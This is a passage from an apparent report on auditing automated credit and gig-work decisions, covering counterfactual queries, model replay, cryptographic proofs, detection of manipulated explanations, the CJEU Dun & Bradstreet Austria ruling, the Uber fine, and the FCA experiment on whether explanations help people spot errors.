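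With a linear model and counterfactual explanations, an auditor needs only one query to check whether the model uses a particular input. The counterfactual is the closest approved profile to a refused applicant's, and it changes each input in proportion to its weight. Suppose the lender approves anyone with 2a + b of at least 10, and an applicant has a = 2 and b = 1. The closest approved profile is a = 4 and b = 2, so the changes, 2 and 1, match the weights. An input with no weight stays the same, so the auditor can check whether the counterfactual changes the input in question.

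This works only if the operator measures distance in a straight line. A lender that prefers to change the fewest inputs would tell this applicant to raise a to 4.5 and leave b alone, even though b has a weight. So the auditor has to know the distance measure before drawing conclusions from an unchanged input.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path that the case took through the tree. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the size of the tree, but the average was much lower in experiments. On a credit-default dataset, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries for a tree with 1,030 nodes, compared with 905 for random testing. For linear models, explanations that give a region and one decision for every case in it did not guarantee an advantage, though typical ones more than halved the number of queries on census data.

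All these savings depend on the auditor knowing the type of model and the operator answering truthfully. If the explanations may be false, checking them takes more work than it saves, and Yadav and colleagues recommend testing without them. If the operator answers every query with a model other than the one it uses for decisions, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the operator give its model to a trusted third party, who then answers the queries. The third party would still need to know that it had received the right model.

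### Version records and replay

An auditor can also test the wrong model without anyone intending to mislead them. If a lender refused an applicant in January and retrained its model in March, an auditor who queries the system in June is testing a model that never scored her. The auditor can confirm that a stored version is the right one by replay, which means running her case through it and checking that it reproduces her original score, decision and reasons.

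For an audit, the lender has to keep the input record as the system scored it, the model file, the cutoff and fixed rules in force that day, and the settings of the explanation program, including the reference applicant and any random seed. An auditor can check that the model file is the original if the lender gave a regulator the file's cryptographic hash on the day it started using the model. The hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and it changes if even one weight changes. A version number is not enough, because someone can change the file without changing its number.

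When a replay fails, the mismatch can help the auditor find the cause. If the score differs, the lender has probably supplied the wrong version or the wrong input record. If the score matches but the reasons don't, the explanation program or its reference has changed, or the program samples at random and the lender didn't keep the seed. If both match but the decision differs, a fixed rule or a loan officer may have intervened.

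The auditor should select the cases from notices that applicants received, because a lender could select only those it knows will match. If 299 randomly chosen cases all match, the auditor can rule out a mismatch rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Matching results identify the system but don't show that its reasons are accurate. Without a hash of the model from the start, the evidence is weaker, because the lender could in principle build a model later to fit the notices it has already sent.

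### Proofs that come with the explanation

Replay requires someone outside the lender to access the model. ExpProof is meant to give a similar assurance to an applicant who never sees the model. Yadav and colleagues designed its proofs to guarantee that the lender used the same committed model for every applicant, and for both the decision and the explanation.

Each proof has to cover every step of LIME. Proving the last step in full, in which LIME fits its simple model, would be slow. The lender instead proves that its solution is close enough to the best one:

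$$l(w)-l(w^*)\;\le\;l(w)-g(u,v)\;\le\;\epsilon$$

Here l(w) is the error of the lender's solution, including a penalty for large weights, and l(w*) is the lowest possible error. The lender also supplies the numbers u and v, from which anyone can calculate g(u, v), a value that is never higher than l(w*). If l(w) is within ε of g(u, v), it is also within ε of l(w*), so nobody has to compute the best solution.

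The variant that the researchers found most practical took an average of 1.17 minutes per proof on tiny models, using 300 artificial records per explanation and a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. At that rate, a lender that refuses 10,000 people a day would need about 195 hours of computing for each day's proofs, although the researchers did not try to speed up the work by running parts of it in parallel. The model's weights also had to be rounded to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1%.

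The proof applies to whatever record went into the model, so it would still be valid if the lender had matched another person's bankruptcy to the applicant's file. Applicants also need to check their proofs against the same published commitment, or the lender could use different models for different people.

To guard against a model that its developer trained to produce harmless-looking explanations, an auditor would need a proof of how the developer trained it. *ZKBoost* (2026) proposes such proofs for XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees. For the largest AI models, even proving that a given model produced a given answer is still impractical. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that this would cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable, and that none of the four vendors it reviewed sold the technique.

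### Comparing audit answers with live decisions

Researchers have shown that operators can make explanations look better under audit than they are in ordinary use. Cen and Alur say one advantage of black-box audits is that the results match the system's behavior in practice, but this is true only if the auditor and ordinary applicants get their answers from the same system.

The cheapest defense is to include real cases among the queries. The auditor collects recent decisions from applicants, submits the same records and compares the answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the probability that such cases expose an operator that falsifies m of its n answers:

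$$P=1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

An auditor can check an operator's answers against cases where the auditor already knows the true answer. With 50 such cases, and an 80% chance that the operator fails to recognize each one, the auditor has an 87% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 5% of its answers, but only an 18% chance if it falsifies 0.5%. Even 0.5% can matter a great deal, since two false answers out of 400 are enough to hide a one-point disparity between two groups of equal size. For an audit of explanations, notices that applicants have already received would make good known cases because they establish both the decision and the reasons given for it.

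Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for a different sign of manipulation. LIME and SHAP query a system with artificial records, so the auditor checks whether the system treats those records differently from real ones. For each record, their method finds the most similar real cases and calculates

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

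The two distances are to similar cases that received the other decision and to similar cases that received the same one. If the system refuses a record that is at distance 1 from similar refused cases and distance 3 from similar approved ones, s is 0.75. If it approves that record, s is 0.25, which is suspicious. The auditor compares the scores of the real and artificial records, and flags the system if the artificial records are much more suspicious. A second program replaces the suspicious artificial records with new ones, so that the explanation describes how the system treats real people.

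In tests on data about reoffending, German credit and crime rates, the method could detect every manipulated system without flagging any that had not been manipulated, given the right threshold. Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but LIME needed one between 0.11 and 0.12. An auditor would be unlikely to pick a threshold in such a narrow range for an unfamiliar system. On the reoffending data, the corrected explanations again showed race as an important factor, which the manipulation had concealed. The detection results became stable with more than about 1,000 artificial records per explained case, so checking 100 cases takes around 100,000 queries.

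Other researchers have changed the explanation tools so that the artificial records stay closer to real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer describe two such tools, Neighborhood SHAP and EMaP, which both reduce the effect of the manipulation. In 2025, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed that auditors can detect false answers by using what they already know about the correct ones, as long as the operator doesn't know exactly what the auditors know. Godinot and colleagues wanted to remove that condition by hiding the queries.

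### Queries that the operator cannot recognize

They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, and had repeatedly run the same searches to delete the ads the regulators would find. Auditors can prevent this kind of selective cleanup by not letting the operator see which cases they are examining.

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the auditor and the operator first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The operator runs its system on all of them and commits to the answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then secretly draws a random sample and retrieves only those answers, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. The operator reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit and doesn't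 have to change its model. Retrieval took about 1 millisecond per query for a 128 KiB database and 3.6 seconds for an 8 GiB one.

The researchers calculated how many answers an operator would have to falsify to hide half of a disparity between groups, and how likely an auditor with 50 known cases would be to detect the falsification.

| Data and groups compared | False answers, queries visible | False answers, queries hidden | Chance of detection, queries visible | Chance of detection, queries hidden |
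|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech online, by language | 7 | 26 | 2% | 3% |

Hiding the queries roughly doubled the chance of detection, but this depends on how cautious the operator is. The candidate set was twice as large as the sample, which doubles the number of false answers without changing their share of the total. The rest of the increase comes from the safety margin an operator needs when it can't see the sample. The figures for hidden queries correspond to removing the whole disparity instead of half of it. An operator willing to accept a higher risk of failing the audit could falsify fewer answers and would be harder to catch. The method also helps little when one group is small and the disparity is slight, as the hate speech row shows.

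The protocol needs the operator's cooperation, so in practice a regulator would have to impose it. The operator knows the candidate set and can adjust its answers across all of it. If the set doesn't resemble the people the system normally decides about, a good result is weak evidence of how the system treats them. Running the model directly on encrypted queries would remove the need for a shared set, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for now, and it often requires changes to the model.

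The protocol was tested on disparities between groups, not on explanations. Extending it to notices looks feasible, because the operator could commit to a short list of reason codes for each candidate along with the decision. Four one-byte codes for each of the 13,500 candidates in the credit card data would take 54 kilobytes, less than the smallest database timed in the tests. The candidate set would also have to contain the altered records that tests of accuracy need, such as a copy of an applicant's record with lower card use. The operator would see every pair of original and altered records, but not which pairs the auditor retrieved.

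## What auditors are told and what affected people are told

An auditor with full access can see a lender's formula, the cutoff in force on a given day and the scores of thousands of other applicants. A refused applicant gets a letter with a few lines of reasons. A short letter does no harm if its reasons are taken accurately from the fuller account given to the auditor, but the lender writes both, and often nobody outside the lender compares them.

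### Why there are two versions

Companies usually keep the long version confidential for commercial reasons. EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet these conditions. If a lender put the formula in every refusal letter, its competitors would soon have it, but an auditor can read it under a duty of confidentiality.

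Other people's privacy also limits what the applicant can be told. To check that the lender treated her like everyone else, she would need to see how it scored similar people, who have not agreed to let her read their credit records.

Operators also fear that people will game the system. Suppose a taxi platform suspends drivers whose trips are more than 30% longer than the shortest route. A dishonest driver who knew the figure could keep his detours to 29%. But a driver who is told only that the platform suspects detours can still reply that a bridge was closed. Fear of gaming is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold the threshold than to withhold the factor. In credit decisions, it is an even weaker reason to withhold the factor, because an applicant who pays down her cards after reading her notice really owes less.

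Finally, the GDPR requires information to be concise and easy to understand, so an operator that sent the whole technical file would not have done its duty either.

Any of the four reasons can justify leaving a factor out of the letter, but not replacing it with a false one. "Late payments, and one factor that we do not disclose" is incomplete but true. An operator can substitute a false reason without intending to deceive, for instance when customer service staff choose reasons from a standard form while the auditor's figures come from the model, or when the operator answers a request months later by calculating a new score.

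### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

An Austrian case shows how much the two versions can differ. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode.

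CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" to produce her score. It challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected any further information. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the firm had breached the GDPR by withholding the information or, at the very least, by not adequately explaining why it could not provide it.

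That decision became final, but the firm sent CK nothing further. She asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the firm comply. The city refused, saying the firm had already done enough. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the firm owed her. The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the firm had to give her. The right-hand column below shows how CK could use each item.

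| Item on the expert's list | What CK could check with it |
|---|---|
| Her personal data, such as date of birth, address and sex | Whether the data are correct |
| The mathematical formula | How the factors combine into a score |
| The value given to her for each factor | Whether the formula produces her score, and which factor lowered it |
| The intervals within which different data get the same value | Whether her data fell into the right interval |
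| Scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Whether the firm really used this rule |

A made-up example shows why "equal weighting" was so little use to her. Suppose the score is the average of three values out of 100, for age, address and sex. Someone with values of 70, 5 and 45 scores 40, and the address clearly brought the score down. Someone with 90 for each factor scores 90. The firm could truthfully tell both people that it had weighted their data equally, because equal weighting can produce any score.

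Even the formula and the three values would not prove much alone. The values 40, 40 and 40 also average 40, so a firm could invent harmless-looking values that fit the score. Other people's scores make such invention harder, because everyone in the same interval must get the same value. The expert's report in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* called for at least 25 comparable cases from the same period, without anonymization, according to the summary in the independent opinion that Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) gave the Court before it ruled.

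Whether 25 cases are enough depends on the formula. A simple scoring table with four factors and six intervals for each has 24 values. Only 21 of them are independent, because adding points to every value of one factor and subtracting the same number from every value of another leaves all scores unchanged. A firm that had used some other rule could choose the values afterwards to fit up to 21 suitably varied cases exactly. Only the other four cases could then show that the table was not the rule the firm had used, and the firm was to draw up the list of cases. An auditor would want more cases and would want to choose them.

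The Vienna court had noticed that the information sent to CK showed very good credit standing, yet the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether people have a right to check that an explanation is true. It reasoned that the right of access would otherwise be worthless, since any company could supply false information.

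### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The court took "procedure" and "principles" partly from the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, which use words with those meanings where the English has "logic". It also relied on the purpose of the right, which is to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, since they can hardly do so without knowing the reasons for it.

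The word "actually" matters most to an auditor because it excludes both a plausible account of how credit scoring generally works and an accurate account of some other calculation. The Court applied this to the contradiction in CK's case. If the firm had not sent her the profile it made for the phone company, she could obtain it under her right of access. If the real result differed from the one based on "equal weighting", the firm also had to explain the difference. An affected person who holds two conflicting accounts can therefore demand that the operator reconcile them.

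On form, the Court held that an operator cannot satisfy the duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complicated system does not excuse the operator from explaining it. The expert's list is hard to reconcile with this, because although the Court did not forbid a national court to order the formula together with an explanation, it clearly did not have a formula in mind. Richard de la Tour had gone further and advised that operators need not disclose algorithms that only a specialist could follow.

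The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In the invented example, the firm could say that an address worth 80 instead of 5 would have raised the score from 40 to 65. This statement is short and useful, and it reveals little of the formula. But CK could not move house to check it, whereas an auditor who can rescore her record can test it in seconds. The firm could also choose this statement from several true ones and leave out the one about her age or sex, a kind of selection that Hinns and colleagues found very hard to detect.

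### Secrets go to the authority or the court

An operator that believes part of an explanation is secret or would reveal other people's data must give the allegedly protected material to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the affected person may see. An Austrian provision denied access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a provision, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

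This takes the decision about secrecy away from the party that benefits from it, but it does less to establish whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked if the authority or court must also verify that the information given to the affected person is accurate. The answer covers only how far the right of access extends. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff are bound to secrecy. They can therefore compare the secret material with the letter, but the judgment does not require them to.

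It is also unclear what CK may verify for herself. Richard de la Tour had advised that the information must be complete enough for the affected person to check its accuracy and to see an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court cited the paragraph just before this passage when it adopted his view that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation, but it did not repeat what he said about verification. It said only that another part of Article 15 lets people make sure their personal data are correct. So CK can check that the firm has her correct date of birth, but she may not be able to check that the firm used it in the way it claims.

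The Court's silence on verification can be read in two ways. A duty to explain what was "actually applied" has little force if nobody can find out what was applied, and the right to contest a decision also supports letting people verify the explanation. But the Vienna court asked explicitly about verification, and the Court's answer does not use the word, which may suggest that it did not intend to grant that power. Richard de la Tour's opinion also leaves room for doubt. It would let people verify the explanation but not see the algorithm, and it accepts that the remaining information may sometimes be too limited for verification. The additional material would then go to the authority or court. He also suggested providing anonymized examples of similar cases to aid understanding, which would at least let someone check whether the stated method fits more than one result.

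CK discovered the falsehood only because a very good rating cannot explain a refusal. If the firm had blamed her address when the real cause was her age, she would have had no evidence to contradict it.

### What followed in Austria

The case went back to the Vienna court, which had to decide what the firm must disclose. It is unclear what that court has since ordered. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), reacted within two weeks by writing to the financial services trade body. It warned that a general description of scoring methods would probably not be enough, and that each explanation must address the individual's case. Companies that invoke trade secrets may have to hand them over to the authority, and those that fail to inform people or cooperate risk a fine.

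Some disputes never reach the content of the explanation, because the company denies that there is an automated decision to explain. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit agency that made this denial. The court disagreed, taking the same view of scores as the Court of Justice had in its SCHUFA ruling. Agencies have a motive to deny it, because admitting it can lead to restrictions on their scoring as well as a duty to explain. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting one complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without his consent.

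Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can demand an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency for information. A lower court ruled in his favor because such scores decisively influence what the agency's clients do. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific automated decision about him, and the mere possibility of one was not enough.

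That is a reasonable reading of a right to learn what was "actually applied", since without a decision there is nothing to explain. But it favors the operator, which has the records. A customer who can no longer pay by invoice at a web shop may not know that a score was the cause, or which agency supplied it.

### Uber's drivers

In a much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in August 2026. It found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers without sufficiently informing them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. When Uber's system flagged possible fraud or a driver's customer ratings were too low, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account, so the driver could not earn through Uber. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent.

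The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. The French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers, and the Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint dates from 2020 and had already led to a 10 million euro fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers. The Dutch authority counted the deactivations as automated because no human took part in them.

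Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports a statement in which the company strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. Uber said that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, and said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

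The number of drivers affects the size of the fine, but not what Uber owed each of them. The dispute over permanent deactivations is more interesting for an auditor because it is a factual question that records should settle. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports a weaker version of Uber's position, that it no longer permanently deactivated accounts through automated systems alone. That is a different claim about the same years from saying that it never did so. If a member of staff reviewed each case, the log should show who opened the file, when, and whether that person could have decided otherwise.

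This omission is more basic than leaving a factor out of a list of reasons, because a driver who does not know that software closed his account has no reason to ask for the logic behind the decision or for a human to review it. Uber could have disclosed that software made the decision without revealing how it detects fraud, so fear that drivers would game the system does not justify withholding that fact.

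### Testing the short version against the full record

An auditor can measure how often the letters sent to affected people depart from the operator's own records. The test has four steps:

1. The operator writes down, before the audit period begins, a rule for turning a full decision record into a short notice.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of decisions and obtains the full record of each, along with whatever the affected person received.
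3. Someone who has not seen the notice sent applies the rule to the record and derives the notice that should have gone out.
4. The auditor compares the two notices and publishes the share of cases in which they differ.

If D is the rule, Rᵢ the full record of case i and Nᵢ the notice sent, the mismatch rate in n cases is

$$\hat m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[D(R_i)\ne N_i\bigr]$$

The auditor must sample from decisions rather than notices, or the sample will miss everyone who received no notice. The auditor should also get some notices directly from the people concerned, because an operator could alter its file copies. To compare reasons that are worded differently, the auditor needs a fixed table of equivalents, so that "high card balances" and "revolving debt too high" count as the same reason.

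The car-loan applicant lost 45 points for late payments, 20 for card balances and 15 for the age of her car. Suppose the lender's rule is to name every factor that accounts for at least 15% of the points lost. All three qualify, at 56%, 25% and 19%, so the notice that lists only late payments and the age of the car does not match the rule. It also would not match a rule to name the top two factors, because card balances come second.

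Besides the factors, a useful rule should fix how the notice describes the result, whether it mentions a human reviewer, and what it must say when the operator withholds something. In CK's case, such a rule would have prevented a record showing poor creditworthiness from producing a letter showing very good credit standing. For a suspended driver, the rule might require the notice to include the sentence "software made this decision without human review" whenever the log lists no reviewer.

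Suppose the auditor examines 400 cases and finds 20 mismatches. The mismatch rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. Twelve notices might omit a reason the rule required, five might give a reason that isn't in the record, and three might wrongly claim that a person had reviewed the case. The auditor should publish these counts separately, because inventing a reason or a reviewer is worse than omitting one of several reasons, and a combined figure would hide the difference.

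The operator can game this test by adopting a weak rule. If the rule is to name only the largest factor, a notice that lists only late payments would match perfectly while leaving out 44% of the points the applicant lost. The auditor should therefore publish the share of lost points left unexplained alongside the mismatch rate. The auditor should also count omissions for secrecy separately, split into those an authority has approved and those for which the operator has merely claimed secrecy.

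A low mismatch rate also does not show that the record is accurate. If the operator writes a false record and derives every letter from it faithfully, the rate will be zero. So the auditor has to replay at least part of the sample and rescore altered versions of it, as earlier sections describe. Comparing the record with the notices then extends the evidence from the system to the letter the affected person received.

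None of the reasons for keeping two versions prevents publishing the mismatch rate, which takes one line to report and reveals no formula, threshold or personal record.

### Confidential audits and people who contest alone

The strongest argument for leaving verification to a confidential auditor is that the affected person usually cannot do it. She has only her own score, which many explanations could fit. Proving that a stated reason is true requires the system's results for altered records, past versions of the system and other people's cases, none of which she can get. An auditor can also find an error that affects thousands of people who never complained. On this view, the affected person needs only a short letter and the knowledge that someone competent checks such letters.

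CK's case shows the risk of relying on that alone. A data protection authority and a court both agreed with her, yet the body responsible for enforcement accepted "equal weighting" as sufficient. The ruling in Luxembourg came more than five years after the final Austrian decision, in a dispute over a contract worth 120 euros a year. The French drivers' complaint took about six years to lead to the large fine. Every dispute about secrets now adds to the authorities' work, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes.

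Affected people also know things that no auditor will find in the file. CK knows where she lives and what she can afford, and a driver knows that the bridge was closed. Both cases began because the people affected noticed something was wrong. The Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, and Sterling traces the Dutch investigation to that effort. A system that gave people less information, on the promise of better audits, would lose many of the complaints that help auditors decide where to look.

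An audit should therefore add to what people receive and never replace it. An affected person should learn, without waiting for any authority, whether software made the decision, what the result was, which of her data counted against her, and what would have changed the outcome. That information lets her contest a wrong fact or an unfair criterion, even though she cannot prove the account is complete. The formula, the thresholds and the comparison cases can stay with the auditor. If secrecy prevents her from checking a point she disputes, the authority should check it in her own case and tell her whether the letter agrees with the record, because a low mismatch rate across 400 other people's cases does not show that her letter is accurate.

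EU law already has a model for going further. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, a court may restrict documents to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Trade Secrets Directive does not extend this to requests under the GDPR, and the Court of Justice did not require it for CK. A court or authority that used the same arrangement could let CK's expert test the formula against comparison cases without making either public. Few people would hire an expert for a dispute over 10 euros a month, but an association could hire one for many people at once, much as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme brought a single complaint for 171 drivers.

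## Whether affected people can use an explanation to find errors

A refused applicant can receive an accurate and complete explanation and still not notice that the decision was wrong. An explanation's usefulness is how often people who receive it notice such errors. An auditor can measure this by giving different groups of people different explanations of the same decisions, then counting how many wrong decisions each group challenges and how many right ones it accepts.

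### The FCA experiment

In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can use explanations to find errors in credit decisions. They ran the study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator. They recruited 8,860 UK adults through an online panel and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of explanation. Everyone judged the same five credit card decisions. For each one, participants imagined being the applicant and read the lender's message and a profile that they were to treat as true. They could then accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

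The algorithm was a small decision tree, built from FCA credit file data, that predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next year. One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were wrongful refusals:

- Wrong data: the lender's message listed a debt collection account, but the profile showed none.
- Overreliance on one factor: the applicant earned £180,000 and used 11% of the available credit, but the tree looked only at a single debt collection account.
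- Ignored facts: the applicant earned £280,000, but the tree decided on payment record and card use without considering income.

The simplest explanation, the data list, showed all six items available to the algorithm, where each came from and the average for past applicants. It included a warning that the algorithm did not always use every item. The factor list showed only the items used in that case, with their importance and the direction of their effect. A combined notice added the sources and averages to the factor list. The fourth notice also gave the exact rule, which in three of the cases was to reject anyone with a debt collection account in the past 24 months.

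The table shows the result for the data list and, for each of the other notices, the difference from that result in percentage points. Differences of two points or more are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval accepted | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
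| Correct refusal accepted | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data challenged | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance challenged | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored facts challenged | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

About half of the participants challenged the refusal that ignored a £280,000 income when given the data list, compared with 31% when given the exact rule. The factor list and the combined notice helped slightly when the data was wrong, so neither was worse than the data list in every case.

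The overall score needs careful interpretation, because someone could get 80% by accepting the approval and challenging every refusal without reading it. Responses to the correct refusal help show whether people did this. In the data-list group, 94% accepted that refusal, so the group was not simply challenging every refusal.

### Confidence and the right grounds

People who saw more of the algorithm's logic felt better equipped to challenge it but were worse at doing so. They were better at identifying which change would most help an applicant, with 83% to 85% answering correctly, compared with 67% of the data-list group. A lender that tested its notices with a satisfaction survey or that quiz question would therefore have chosen one that left more errors unchallenged. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found the opposite misjudgment, in which people acting as lenders undervalued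 explanations that improved their decisions.

In its message, the lender promised to reconsider only if the applicant gave a "valid, appropriate reason", so a challenge on the wrong grounds might fail. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how many challengers picked the right error from a list. Multiplying those shares by the challenge rates gives the proportion of all participants who challenged and picked the right error. For wrong data, this was just under two-thirds with the data list and about three-quarters with the factor list, a much larger gain than the two points in the table. For ignored facts, it was 31% with the data list and 14% with the exact rule.

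The same calculation is not useful for the overreliance case. Most challengers in that case said the algorithm had ignored something important, which was also true. The FCA attributes their low score to the similarity of the two answers.

### Why more detail might hide an error

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses and call for further research to test them. The first is that errors are harder to spot when an explanation lists more items. In the wrong-data case, the factor list had one row and the data list had six, so the false entry was easier to find in the factor list. The second is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the logic makes sense.

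The number of items can't explain the overreliance result, because the factor list had only one row there too, yet people did worse with it than with the six-row data list. The second hypothesis fits better. Adding the rule to the combined notice, with nothing else changed, cut correct challenges by 12 points for overreliance and 5 for ignored facts, but by only 2 for wrong data. A reader who checks the £180,000 earner's refusal against the rule will find that the lender applied it correctly.

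Some of the data list's advantage may also come from showing the £280,000 income beside the average of £43,166, which makes the refusal look odd at once. The other notices left income out because the algorithm had not considered it. Participants who saw those notices could still find the income in the profile, but not the average. This difference does not explain the harm done by adding the rule.

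Lenders can draw only limited conclusions from the experiment because nobody in it saw reasons together with the full data list. The combined notice covered only the factors that the algorithm had considered. American lenders couldn't send the data list alone, because they must name the principal reasons.

Earlier experiments support the idea that people overlook things when they have too much to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom.

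In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected that price less than people who could not, even though a short list of weights made the model's predictions easier to anticipate. The difference disappeared in the third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but a warning about the unusual combination of rooms essentially removed it. All four experiments concerned apartment prices, and participants used the model as an adviser rather than contesting a decision about themselves. Still, a lender could easily try either remedy in a refusal letter, by asking the applicant to check her data before she reads the reasons or by pointing out that her income is far above the average.

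### How far the FCA results reach

Random assignment makes the comparison between notices fairly reliable for these five cases. The detection rates are less reliable and are probably higher than they would be in real life. Three of the four refusals were wrong, and participants knew that errors were possible. They had a correct profile beside the lender's message, while a real applicant has to remember or look up her own record. Challenging a decision had no downside for them, and they didn't have to persuade anyone on appeal. On the other hand, a real applicant has more at stake and knows her own circumstances, which may help her notice errors.

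The simplified algorithm also meant that only the wrong-data case contained an error participants could verify. In the other two, the researchers counted the refusal as wrong because it differed from their own prediction of who would miss a payment. A lender might well defend refusing a high earner with a recent debt collection account, so a participant who accepted that decision was not obviously mistaken. Each type of error also had only one case, so the gap between 77% and 51% may be due to the particular applicants as much as to the type of error.

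### What people add to an explanation

Readers can also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an invented application for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what the explanations showed, but when they needed information the explanations lacked, they often made it up without noticing. Some, for instance, judged an input's importance by the shape of a curve showing how the prediction changes with that input.

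Giving people more explanations, in a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these beliefs. The researchers then built a chatbot that first says what the current explanation cannot show and why, then supplies another. In a study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognize unsupported conclusions. The study measured whether people understood the explanations, not whether they found wrong decisions, but misunderstanding an explanation can keep people from looking for errors. For example, an applicant who thinks her notice lists everything the lender considered has no reason to look for an error elsewhere.

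Counterfactual explanations carry the same risk. Suppose the car-loan applicant's 45-point loss for late payments came from another person's record. The lender could truthfully tell her that lower card balances and a newer car would have got her the loan, and she would not learn that late payments had counted against her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls counterfactuals an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data or computation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) extends the criticism to LIME and similar methods. These methods can reveal that a system behaves strangely near a person's case, such as by lowering a score when income rises, but that is not sufficient grounds to overturn the decision.

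### Explanations and evidence in court

Legal disputes have a more definite outcome than experiments because somebody wins or loses. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) coded 168 cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, people contesting the decision succeeded in 101 of 109 where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 where they had none. The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. With access, 94% succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access failed.

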